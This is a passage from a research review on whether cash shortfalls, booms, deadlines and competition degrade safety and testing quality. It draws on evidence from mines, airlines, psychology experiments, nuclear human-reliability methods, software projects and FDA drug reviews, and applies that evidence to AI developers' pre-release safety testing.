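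Charles and colleagues isolated the effect of money by studying companies that own mines producing different metals. If the price of silver rises, a company with a silver mine and a gold mine has more cash for both, but no new reason to speed up production at the gold mine. A 1% rise in the price of the metals from a company's other mines lowered a mine's injury rate by about 0.02%. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company didn't mine had no such effect. So extra cash does seem to improve safety somewhat when it doesn't come with a reason to produce more.

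This helps explain why economists had found more injuries both in firms short of cash and during economic booms. Charles and colleagues cite a study of exports by Hummels, Munch and Xiang (2016), in which higher foreign demand also led to more injuries and sickness among workers.

### Airlines

Factory and mine injuries mostly harm the firm's own workers, but airline accidents also harm customers, who can't judge a flight's safety before they board. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and tested whether each airline's operating profit margin predicted its accidents the following year. She controlled for the number and length of flights and for changes in conditions over time. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, particularly among small and medium-sized airlines. Accidents are hard to conceal but rare (an average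 of 1.35 per airline per year), so the estimates are imprecise. Rose had no usable data on maintenance or training, so she couldn't show what the less profitable airlines did differently.

Later studies disagree about how profitability relates to airline safety. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, again found that lower profits went with worse safety. *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* reports some evidence that profitability affects accidents, but no effect in tests of those two variables alone. Madsen studied 133 airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. Each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored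 link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*.

In both Madsen's study and Caskey and Ozel's, the danger is greatest when a small extra effort could decide whether the firm hits its target. An airline that is far below its target may have little to gain from neglecting safety. Madsen's result is hard to reconcile with the view that the least profitable firms are the least safe, although Rose measured profit itself and Madsen measured distance from a target.

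In *Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance*, Stamolampros (2022) studied the whole American airline industry month by month. Accidents and lesser incidents rose with fuel prices, interest rates and stock market volatility. He then tested whether managers' decisions, measured by safety violations, or staff unhappiness, measured by employees' online reviews, better explained the pattern. The results favoured managers' decisions, but both measures are crude.

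### Which pressure does an AI developer face?

A well-funded AI developer racing to release a model is more like a mine during a price boom than a factory in debt. It can pay for evaluators and computing power, but each week of testing delays revenue and may let a rival win its customers. A smaller developer that will run out of money unless it releases something soon is more like the indebted firms Cohn and Wardlaw studied. If either has promised investors a product by the end of the quarter, Caskey and Ozel's study is the closest comparison.

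Competition can create any of these pressures. A price war reduces a developer's cash, and a race for customers gives it more to lose by waiting. Most of these studies didn't measure competition, though Stamolampros also examined whether airline mishaps varied with the level of competition in the market. The studies mainly show how firms respond to pressure, not whether rivals cause it (the first link).

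The mining study also gives a reason to doubt that generous funding would protect safety testing. A 1% price rise increased the injury rate by about 0.16% at mines belonging to companies with several mines, which can draw on one another's cash, but by only 0.07% at stand-alone mines. This difference could be due to chance, and the problem with measuring injury rates also applies. But the difference fits the theory that a firm with plenty of cash gains little safety from extra revenue and still has a reason to hurry. An AI developer can use money to run its automated tests on more computers, but a slow test with human participants still delays the release.

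## How does having less time change the accuracy of a judgement?

A developer could run every planned test before a tight deadline and still miss a hazard because the people interpreting the results were in a hurry. The injury studies can't show how much hurrying matters, since none of them measured the pace of work separately. Psychologists can measure its effect in the laboratory by controlling how much time people get. People who hurry usually make more errors, especially on problems that require reasoning, though doctors who diagnose cases under time pressure don't always do worse.

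### The speed–accuracy trade-off

People can usually answer sooner only by making more errors, a pattern called the *speed–accuracy trade-off*. In 1911 the psychologist Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different lengths and had them press a button to say which was longer. Their accuracy varied systematically with how long they took to answer. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews a century of such experiments and notes the same pattern in monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants.

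Some experimenters tell people to hurry. Others set a deadline and sound a tone when an answer comes too late. Paul Fitts used points instead. A fast, correct answer always earned 1 point. In his speed condition, people lost 0.5 points for a correct but slow answer and 0.1 for a wrong but fast one. In his accuracy condition, he swapped the penalties. People shifted towards speed or accuracy to suit the penalties, even without spoken instructions. An employer who is harder on late work than on mistakes gives staff a similar incentive to hurry.

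Time pressure can add many more errors on hard problems than on easy ones. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes an experiment in which Leon and Revelle (1985) gave 120 college students 100 geometric puzzles. With no time limit, students got 1.2% of the simple puzzles and 8.3% of the complex ones wrong. Under time pressure, they got 4.6% and 37.5% wrong. Both error rates roughly quadrupled, which meant about 3 more errors per 100 simple puzzles and 29 more per 100 complex ones.

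Leon and Revelle told the hurried students that each puzzle would soon vanish from the screen and would count as an error if they hadn't solved it by then. Only a fifth actually vanished, and those stayed up long enough to solve. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people believe they are short of time and feel that their ability is being judged. A real shortage of time could have a different effect.

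Hurried people may make more mistakes because they guess more often, because they settle for less evidence, or both. If they only guessed more often, their other answers would be as accurate as usual. Yellott's results on an easy colour task fitted this explanation. But when Swensson used a harder task and set aside the likely guesses, the accuracy of the remaining answers still varied with the time people took, so they seem to have been settling for less evidence.

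### The drift-diffusion model

The mathematician Abraham Wald worked on a practical version of this problem. A factory wants to know whether a batch of its product has too many defects, and each item it inspects provides information but costs time. Wald's procedure was to keep inspecting until the evidence for one answer passed a set threshold. Psychologists later applied the idea to human choices, and the *drift-diffusion model* is one of the main results. It works as follows:

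1. The person's evidence starts at 0, halfway between two boundaries a distance *a* apart. The boundary at +*a*/2 stands for the right answer and the one at −*a*/2 for the wrong answer.
2. The evidence drifts towards the right answer at an average rate *v*, the *drift rate*, which is higher for easier problems and more skilled people.
3. Random noise of size *s* pushes the evidence up and down along the way.
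4. The person answers as soon as the evidence reaches either boundary.

Someone who hurries moves the boundaries closer together. The evidence then reaches one of them sooner, but the noise is more likely to carry it to the wrong one. Two formulas give the size of each effect:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(*va*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/2*v*) × tanh(*va*/2*s*²)

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*, and tanh(*x*) is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as *x* grows.

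The error formula comes from comparing each path that ends at the correct boundary with its mirror image, which ends at the wrong one. The path to the correct boundary is exp(*va*/*s*²) times as likely. If *v* and *s* are both 1 and *a* is 2, the odds of a correct answer are exp(2) to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, which means about 12% of answers are wrong. The evidence finishes at +1 in 88% of cases and at −1 in 12%, so its average finishing point is 0.76. Since it drifts at a rate of 1, a decision takes 0.76 units of time on average.

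If the person hurries and reduces *a* to 1, the odds of a right answer fall to 2.7 to 1, so the error rate rises to 27%. The mean decision time falls to 0.23 units. The person takes 70% less time and makes more than twice as many errors.

The model is a simplification. Real response times also include the time spent seeing the problem and pressing the button. Heitz notes that hurrying may change other things besides the boundaries, such as how strongly the brain responds to evidence.

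Hurrying can also be the sensible choice for the person doing it. Suppose someone earns a point for each right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one and waits 1 unit of time between problems. With *a* at 2, they earn 0.88 points every 1.76 units, or 0.50 per unit of time. With *a* at 1, they earn 0.73 points every 1.23 units, or 0.59 per unit of time. If the wait is 5 units, being careful earns more (0.153 points per unit of time, compared with 0.140). Heitz reports that people become faster and less accurate when experimenters shorten the wait. A tester with a long queue of results to check may have the same reason to be less careful, if missing something has little consequence for the tester.

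### What extra time buys

The table shows what happens in the model as the person becomes more careful, with *v* and *s* still at 1.

| Distance between boundaries (*a*) | Mean decision time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure guessing) | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 12% |
| 3 | 1.36 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 1.93 | 1.8% |

The first 0.23 units of time cut the error rate by 23 percentage points, while the last 0.57 units cut it by only 3. Losing a little time should hardly matter to a team that has plenty, but it could be serious for a team that is already rushed.

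But the last step in the table still removes about 60% of the remaining errors. Pew (1969), in *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic*, found a similar pattern across a wide variety of tasks. The logarithm of the odds of a correct answer rose linearly with response time, so each equal increase in time multiplied the odds by about the same amount. The value of extra time therefore depends on how much harm an error does. Reducing the error rate from 4.7% to 1.8% matters little in a quiz, but could be worth a long delay if each error is a dangerous capability that testers missed.

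Psychologists often describe how accuracy changes with time using a curve that Wickelgren (1977) discussed. Accuracy stays at chance for a short time, then rises steeply and levels off at a limit. How steeply it rises depends on the person. Heitz and Engle asked people to identify a letter surrounded by distracting letters, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. People who could hold more information in mind improved faster as they took more time, but they did no better than others at the fastest speeds, and both groups seemed to reach the same accuracy when they had enough time.

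*Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* explains that neither speed nor accuracy alone measures ability, because people balance the two differently. It is therefore risky to judge people from a single speed.

### How engineers estimate human error when time is short

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other hazardous sites estimate how often operators will make mistakes. They usually start with a basic error rate for the task and multiply it to allow for bad conditions.

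One widely used method for estimating human error is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART, 1985). In HEART, time pressure makes an error up to about 11 times as likely, compared with 1.4 times for boredom (Bell and Williams, 2016, *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*). Analysts scale the multiplier down when the pressure is below the maximum. If a task has a basic error rate of 1%, maximum time pressure raises it to 11%, and half that pressure raises it to 6%.

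Bell and Williams checked HEART against newer research and kept 32 of its 38 original multipliers, including the one for time pressure. That doesn't necessarily confirm the time-pressure multiplier, because they kept multipliers if new evidence supported them or if there was no new evidence against them. They screened some 25,000 papers, but only 180 had usable data on errors and met their other standards. They relied on expert judgement to estimate the worst case for each condition, and they acknowledge substantial gaps in the data.

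Another method, SPAR-H, came out of work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It starts with an error rate of 1% for diagnosing a problem and 0.1% for carrying out an action. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces the multipliers SPAR-H applies for available time to an older handbook, THERP, which gives error rates for control-room crews diagnosing an abnormal event.

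| Available time in SPAR-H | Matching time in THERP | Multiplier | Error rate for a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | 1 minute | None (failure is certain) | 100% |
| Barely adequate | 20 minutes | 10 | 10% |
| Nominal | 30 minutes | 1 | 1% |
| Extra | 1 hour | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Expansive | 1 day | 0.01 | 0.01% |

These figures imply that a crew with 20 minutes instead of 30 makes ten times as many errors. Such round numbers look more precise than they are. Boring and Blackman warn that the main data sources in their field are fallible and generalise only so far. *Expert judgments for performance shaping Factors' multiplier design in human reliability analysis* re-estimates the multipliers from the opinions of 17 licensed operators and describes the field as still heavily reliant on expert judgement.

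Experiments point to smaller multipliers. In the studies that Xing and colleagues collected, time pressure and stress multiplied errors by 1.2 to 2 when people had to detect something, and by 1.5 to 7 when they had to understand a situation or make a decision. Time pressure and stress often had no effect on carrying out an action, yet SPAR-H uses the same time multipliers for actions as for diagnosis. Xing and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 125 studies by Szalma and others, which found that time pressure reduced accuracy about twice as much in thinking tasks as in perception tasks. On the thinking tasks, the average person under time pressure did about as well as someone at the 25th percentile of those who weren't under pressure.

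Most of this evidence comes from outside nuclear plants. Xing and colleagues report that the main databases of errors in nuclear simulators don't record time pressure. In the simulated task that Liu and Li (2014) describe in *Human Error Data Collection and Comparison with Predictions by SPAR-H*, people made fewer errors when they had more time, as SPAR-H predicts. But they made more errors overall than it predicts, so its basic error rates may be too low even if its multipliers for time are too high.

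*Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) points out that a single estimate of how long a task takes can hide some of the risk. Suppose crews need 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and have 25 minutes available. If the times they need follow a bell curve, about 16% of crews will run out of time. If the time available also varies, with the same standard deviation, the figure rises to about 24%.

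### Diagnosis under time pressure

Medical diagnosis is closer to safety testing than pressing buttons is, because it takes expertise and the evidence can be ambiguous. Studies of diagnosis under time pressure have had mixed results. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, a narrative review, describes an experiment in which researchers gave 42 physicians written cases and made some of them feel they were falling behind. Those physicians were faster and less accurate than the others, but two other studies didn't find the same result.

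*Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* also reports no significant effect. Emergency physicians under time pressure spent less time on a case of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, but how often they listed it as a possible diagnosis did not differ significantly (*P* = 0.09). The study had only 39 physicians, so it could easily have missed a sizeable effect. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* describes a related experiment with 30 emergency medicine residents. The researchers expected time pressure to do most harm to the residents they interrupted most. The results did not show this, but the experiment tested interruptions under pressure more than time pressure itself.

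The largest effect comes from an experiment in which people had to look for evidence. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants first answered clinical questions unaided and with no time limit. They got about a third right, roughly what they would get by guessing among three options. They then tried again with a system for searching the medical literature. The group under low time pressure got 64.7% right, compared with 54.9% under medium pressure and 41.0% under high pressure. The groups' starting scores differed slightly, but searching improved the low-pressure group's score by 29 percentage points and the high-pressure group's by only 10.

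This may help explain the mixed results. A physician reading a short written case already has most of the evidence and may recognise the illness quickly, whereas someone who has to search for evidence can run out of time before finding the answer. Xing and colleagues found that people under stress made worse decisions because they stopped collecting information too early and considered fewer alternatives. Testers of AI models must produce most of their own evidence, so the search experiment is probably the better guide to their work.

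Experts can partly compensate for a lack of time. The review of physicians' reasoning also describes interviews with 21 general practitioners about working out of hours. The doctors dealt with the immediate problem and then stopped gathering information, but made sure the patient had a reliable safety net.

### From seconds to weeks

Most of the experiments concern one person making a decision in seconds or minutes, whereas testing an AI model can take weeks, and teams share the work with software. The trade-off in the drift-diffusion model holds only if the drift rate stays the same, but a developer can change how fast evidence comes in. If *v* doubles to 2 while *a* is 1, the error rate is 12%, the same as the careful person's in the earlier example, and the mean decision time is 0.19 units, a quarter of that person's. Two testers who collect independent evidence and pool it need half as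 long as one to reach the same accuracy.

In practice, the gain from adding testers would probably be smaller, because colleagues who use the same methods miss the same problems and their evidence isn't independent. Xing and colleagues also report that time pressure and stress impair communication within teams and make people less aware of what their colleagues are doing, although they found no error rates for these effects.

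Some errors don't come from noise, such as those caused by a badly designed test, and running the test for another week won't fix its design. The experiments can't measure the value of designing a better test, because the experimenter chooses the problem.

Automation also leaves some judgements to people, such as whether a strange result comes from a bug in the test or a real danger. If software produces twice as many results for the same staff to interpret by the same date, they have half as long for each one. Experiments with software testers resemble this work more closely than Henmon's experiment with lines does.

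## Does schedule pressure produce more software defects and less testing?

Software developers usually get more done per hour under schedule pressure, but in most studies the quality of their work falls. They also report that code review and testing suffer, although few researchers have counted the tests that hurried teams skip. This evidence is more relevant to AI developers than the evidence from mines and factories, because software teams, like AI developers, look for faults before a release date.

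### Counting the studies

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) screened 5,414 sources and found 102 relevant papers. The papers measure pressure in very different ways. Some researchers asked project leaders whether deadline pressure was higher than average. Others compared the schedule a customer had negotiated with the time the team thought it needed, or looked at how unevenly tasks were spread over the months. A few tried to detect pressure from skin conductance or the tone of written messages. Experimenters created pressure by setting time limits, making tasks harder or rewarding people for finishing early.

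Only 13 of the papers measured outcomes and tested them statistically. Nine of these found lower quality under pressure, two found no significant difference and two had no data on quality. Kuutila and colleagues also count three papers that found higher quality, but those three are among the nine because they had results in both directions. The count goes by the direction of each result, regardless of its size, and in two of the nine papers the drop in quality could easily have been due to chance.

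Ten of the 13 papers had data on speed or effort. Seven found that people worked more efficiently under pressure, and two found that they worked less efficiently. Two found that moderate pressure helped but heavy pressure didn't. One of these two is also counted among the seven, because it studied two kinds of pressure.

Most models that companies use to estimate software costs are based on the opposite assumption, that compressing a schedule increases the total work. Kuutila and colleagues suggest that both views could be right over different periods. A hurried team saves hours before the release but may spend them later fixing its mistakes, and a study that stops at the release date doesn't count that later work.

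### Experiments with testers and programmers

In the experiment most relevant to safety testing, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (*Time Pressure*, 2014) gave 54 Finnish students written requirements for a cash machine and, in a second session, for an online shop. The students had to design test cases for the system and list defects in the requirements, such as missing rules for withdrawals by credit card. Most students worked once under time pressure and once without it, which gave 97 sets of results.

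There was no time limit, but in the pressure condition the students' marks depended on how fast they finished. A student who took 45 minutes kept the mark they had earned. Each minute under 45 raised it by 2% and each minute over lowered it by 2%, so finishing in 25 minutes multiplied it by 1.4. The marks counted for only 3.6% of the course total, but the students still worked much faster.

| Average result | Under pressure | No pressure |
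|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Test case score | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Test case score per hour | 32.5 | 22.7 |

The hurried students found 9% fewer defects, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a small gain. Students who spent longer found more defects, so Mäntylä and colleagues think pressure reduced the number found by making people spend less time, not by making them worse at finding defects. If so, a developer could make up the loss by adding testers. But the researchers didn't record how serious each defect was, so the hurried students could have missed the worst ones.

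Experience may also matter. Students who had worked in the software industry found 4.8 defects under pressure and 4.2 without it, while the others found 4.1 under pressure and 5.1 without it. This contrast could be due to chance, but it matches studies of accountants and golfers in which experts did better when they hurried and novices did worse.

In an earlier experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen, 130 students tested software by hand. Those with less time found fewer defects each but more per hour. Several hurried testers' combined reports could match the results of unhurried testers with 59% less effort, or cover 71% more defects with the same effort, though someone would have to remove the duplicates. Mäntylä and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups worked under different conditions, so time may not explain the whole difference.

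Time pressure doesn't speed up all work. In an experiment by Topi and others, people who had less time to write database queries were no more productive per minute and got fewer queries right. Mäntylä and colleagues suggest that pressure suits tasks where the aim is to find as many things as possible, but not tasks that need a single correct answer. Testing an AI model includes both, since testers look for as many ways around its safeguards as they can and also have to decide whether it has crossed a danger threshold.

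Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2001), in *Impact of Effort Estimates on Software Project Work*, studied a subtler form of pressure by giving programmers a low estimate of how long their work should take. According to Mäntylä and colleagues, the programmers spent less effort and made more errors. This suggests an over-optimistic plan can harm quality even if nobody enforces it, but the experiment had only ten programmers.

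### Commercial projects

*Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time* (Nan and Harter, 2009) used company records of 66 projects, which can show effects over months that a two-hour session with students can't. Kuutila and colleagues report that projects took the least time and effort when budget pressure was moderate, and more when it was low or high. Projects with tighter schedules finished sooner, with no such turning point in the data.

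The results on quality are hard to interpret because Kuutila and colleagues describe the measure in two conflicting ways. They report that it has a correlation of −0.51 with budget pressure and +0.51 with schedule pressure. If the measure is defects relative to program size, as in their table, the second figure would mean more defects under schedule pressure, but if it is quality, as in their text, the same figure would mean higher quality. Either way, these would be weak evidence because they are simple correlations, not adjusted for project size or complexity.

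An earlier paper from the same research, *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003), shows how such a measure can mislead. It used records from 1984 to 1994 at one large information technology company and defined pressure as the fraction that management cut from the team's own estimate. If a team asked for 20 weeks and got 12, the pressure was 0.4. Projects finished soonest at a pressure of 0.55 and took the least effort at 0.74, which for this team would mean schedules of about 9 and 5 weeks. Either teams padded their estimates heavily or the fitted curve is unreliable at high pressure.

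Nan and colleagues found no significant effect of schedule pressure on quality, but they studied few projects and could easily have missed one. More importantly, they measured quality as lines of code per defect found in the final rounds of testing, so less testing can make a program look better. Suppose a program of 10,000 lines contains 50 defects. A team that tests thoroughly and finds 40 scores 250 lines per defect, while a team that rushes its testing and finds 20 scores 500. Any study that counts defects found before release has this problem if pressure also reduces testing.

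Other company data in the review suggest that schedule pressure does harm. Cataldo found that the expected number of defects was 47% higher in projects with the most uneven monthly workloads than in those with the least uneven. Langer and others found that schedule pressure was associated with higher costs and less satisfied clients, even after they allowed for project size. At one telecoms company, staff attributed 40% of defects to time pressure, including 70% of faulty algorithms but only 17% of missing or wrong functions. Such attributions are open to hindsight bias, and time pressure is convenient to blame.

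### What hurried teams leave out

Testing is especially vulnerable to delays because it traditionally comes last. Suppose a team plans 20 weeks of development and 6 weeks of testing before a fixed release date. If development takes 23 weeks, a 15% overrun, testing loses half its time even if no manager decides that it matters less. Kuutila and colleagues found more papers about pressure on quality assurance than on any other phase of development, and they suggest this is because testing comes last.

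Developers' own accounts support the claim that short schedules reduce testing. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, three-quarters named time pressure as an obstacle, making it the most common answer. Interviewees in two other studies said that teams under pressure cut back on unit testing, which checks small pieces of a program separately. Verner and others found that an aggressive delivery date had led to missing quality checks in six of eight cases, but they studied only failed projects, and successful ones may have skipped checks too.

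A team may also choose a poor solution to protect its own deadline or budget. Lavallée and Robillard saw this at a telecoms company where a problem needed a proper company-wide fix. No team had the budget for it, so at least 12 teams each made the same cheap patch.

### Austin's model of hidden shortcuts

Managers can't easily see many of these shortcuts. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes a team that was behind schedule installing software at a new factory. The developers met the deadline by taking a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, by which time their role would be less obvious. The software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

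The example comes from Austin (2001), whose *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* uses game theory to work out when developers would do this. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A manager sets each developer a deadline but can't judge the quality of the work, because the developer knows more about it.
2. Some deadlines turn out to be impossible to meet without a shortcut.
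3. A developer with an impossible deadline can take a hidden shortcut and report success, or do the work properly and report that it is late.
4. Reporting late harms the developer's career, especially if colleagues seem to be on time.
5. The developer cares about quality, so a shortcut also has a personal cost. The developer chooses whichever option costs less.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the result is surprising. Here, taking a shortcut loses a developer 4 points, and reporting a delay loses them 10 points multiplied by the share of colleagues who report being on time. The table shows how many points a developer loses by reporting a delay when colleagues are honest.

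| Deadline policy | Impossible deadlines | Cost of reporting late | Cheaper choice | Shortcuts per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack added | 10% | 9 | Shortcut | 10 |
| Best estimate | 40% | 6 | Shortcut | 40 |
| Aggressive | 70% | 3 | Report late | 0 |

Adding slack makes impossible deadlines rarer, but the few developers who still run out of time stand out more, so they have a stronger reason to hide it with a shortcut. When most people miss their deadlines, being late carries little stigma, and a shortcut gains them little.

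Austin therefore recommends that managers keep two sets of dates. They would add slack to the estimates they use for planning, so that the company doesn't promise customers too much. They would give developers earlier deadlines, which everyone understands as targets that few people regularly meet.

Austin's argument is theoretical and depends on how managers treat lateness. Ladha objects in a critique of the paper that developers who always work towards unrealistic deadlines may lose motivation or burn out. The simplified version has the further weakness that a team that already cuts corners may continue to do so. If colleagues hide their shortcuts, everyone else appears to be on time, and reporting late carries the full 10-point penalty under any policy.

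The recommendation would also be hard to apply to an AI release date that a company has announced to customers and investors, because missing it would really hurt the company. The same reasoning also suggests making shortcuts easier to detect. If inspections raised the penalty for a shortcut from 4 points to 7, developers with best-estimate deadlines would report late instead. Outside evaluators who could see which tests a developer had run might have this effect.

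### Frequent releases without a rush

A company that releases software every few weeks isn't necessarily under schedule pressure. Each release contains fewer changes to test, and a feature that isn't ready can wait for the next one. If the next release is a year away, missing the current one delays the feature by a year, so infrequent releases can create more pressure than frequent ones.

Many software teams now use *agile* methods, working in short cycles and testing as they go. Kuutila and colleagues describe one study in which overtime fell and customers became more satisfied after a company adopted such a method. They also describe a large company where teams met their release dates more reliably when they had a few unscheduled days or weeks after each period of development. But agile teams that fall behind face the same pressure as other teams, and some neglect testing.

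When the web browser Firefox moved to rapid releases, the project narrowed each round of regression testing, which reruns old tests to check that new changes haven't broken anything. Mäntylä and colleagues report that it also hired contractors and relied less on its large community of volunteer testers. Testing took place closer to the deadlines. A smaller release may need less coverage, so the narrower scope alone doesn't show that more defects reached users.

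The case for frequent releases depends on each one being a small change. That may be true of a minor update, but not of a new AI model with much greater abilities. Releasing new models twice as often doesn't halve the number of dangerous capabilities a developer has to test for in each one.

### Doubling output with AI

AI coding tools can speed up development without giving anyone an earlier deadline. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. Output meant the number of *pull requests*, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed per month. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

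The company reached its target in the tenth month. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times.

| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
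| Changes that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company made about 3,100 changes at the end for every 1,000 it made before. Reviewers commented on about 390 of the original 1,000 and 650 of the later 3,100, so they did more substantial reviewing in total. But the number of changes that no human reviewed rose from 110 to nearly 1,000. Similarly, an AI developer could run more safety tests than before and still check a smaller share of what its models can do.

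The output target probably wasn't the main cause. Output rose by only about 10% when the company announced the target, and most of the remaining increase followed each developer's own use of AI. The study couldn't separate the target's effect from other changes across the company at the time. It is therefore weaker evidence about deadlines than about what happens when people produce work faster than others can check it.

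### What reverts leave out

Although people reviewed less of the code, the share of changes that reverted (undid) earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that counting reverts misses many defects, as well as incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

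Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo it. Often they write a new fix instead. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use seen at the end of the study, bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code.

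Less review could also hide a decline in quality. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 changes are faulty, and the company notices and reverts half of them. Its revert rate is 1%. If the number of faulty changes doubles to 40 but the company notices and reverts only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 1%, but the number of faulty changes left in the code has tripled from 10 to 30.

The company was making about three times as many changes, so even an unchanged fault rate would mean more faults in total. That matters for safety if one serious fault is enough to cause harm. The revert rate also gives a trivial display error the same weight as a security hole that goes undiscovered for a year.

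Other research on AI-written code has mixed results. He and colleagues cite an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, in which open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor sped up for a while but ended up with more complex code. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later had to modify AI-assisted code found it no harder to maintain. Standard measures of software delivery, such as those from Google's DORA research programme, don't settle the question either, because they are based on the assumption that people write the code and so don't track how much of it anyone has read.

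## Do deadlines and rivals make testing and review less reliable?

Drug regulators, vehicle inspectors and laboratory scientists have more in common with AI safety testers than miners do, because checking is a large part of their job. Studies of all three suggest that checks become less reliable when a deadline is close or rivals are nearby, although US government analysts dispute the best-known result on drug review. Competition between English hospitals, however, seems to have reduced deaths in one period and increased them in another. The effect of competition depends largely on whether the people choosing a product or service can tell how good it is.

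### Drug reviews that end just before a deadline

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new medicines companies may sell in the United States. In the two decades before 1992 it had no deadlines for these decisions, and critics complained that it was too slow. That year Congress passed a law under which drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews. In return, the FDA had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time. It had six months for priority drugs, which promised a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest. Congress cut the second deadline to ten months in 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff.

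Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before its review deadline with drugs it approved earlier or later in the review. Those approved just before the deadline had more safety problems once they were on sale. FDA analysts, including Clark Nardinelli, disputed the data. The researchers corrected their data but stood by their conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) revisited the question using a longer period.

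The 2012 paper shows clearly that deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. Relative to the baseline in the paper's model, approvals of priority drugs were eight times as frequent in the sixth month of review as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as frequent as in the eighth. Before the law, approvals did not peak in the sixth month. Approvals of other drugs peaked in the twelfth month when the deadline was twelve months, and in the tenth after Congress shortened the deadline. The new fees also paid for more reviewers, but extra staff alone wouldn't produce a peak that moved with the deadline.

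Carpenter and colleagues followed 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007 to see whether the decisions also got worse. The table compares drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with the others. A boxed warning is the most prominent safety warning on a drug's label. The confidence intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| What happened after approval | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
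|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Company stopped selling a dosage form | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

An odds ratio of 3.27 means that the odds of a warning were 3.27 times as high, not that 3.27 times as many drugs got one. If 10 in 100 drugs from other points in the review later received a warning, their odds would be 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 3.27 gives odds of 0.36, or about 27 in 100 drugs. That would still be a large difference, but the intervals are so wide that the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large.

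The FDA often consults committees of outside experts on difficult applications, and it settles the wording of a drug's label at the end of the review. Some evidence suggests that it may skip or rush these steps when time is short. In a 2003 government survey, staff complained of too little time to debate applications, and there was concern that the agency rushed to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under the deadline law were less likely to go before an expert committee than earlier drugs. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline seemed less likely to go before one than other drugs under the same law, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

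### The dispute over drug deadlines

The main weakness of this comparison is that drugs don't reach the last two months by chance. A drug with excellent trial results may win approval early, while one with a worrying side effect may take until the deadline. Problem drugs could then bunch near the deadline even if reviewers were equally careful throughout. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, the company's experience and the year of the application. They also got similar results when they compared the drugs with ones the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before any deadline existed. This check is useful because a difficult drug would have been slow in the earlier period too. But no adjustment of this kind can fully account for what reviewers saw in the trial data.

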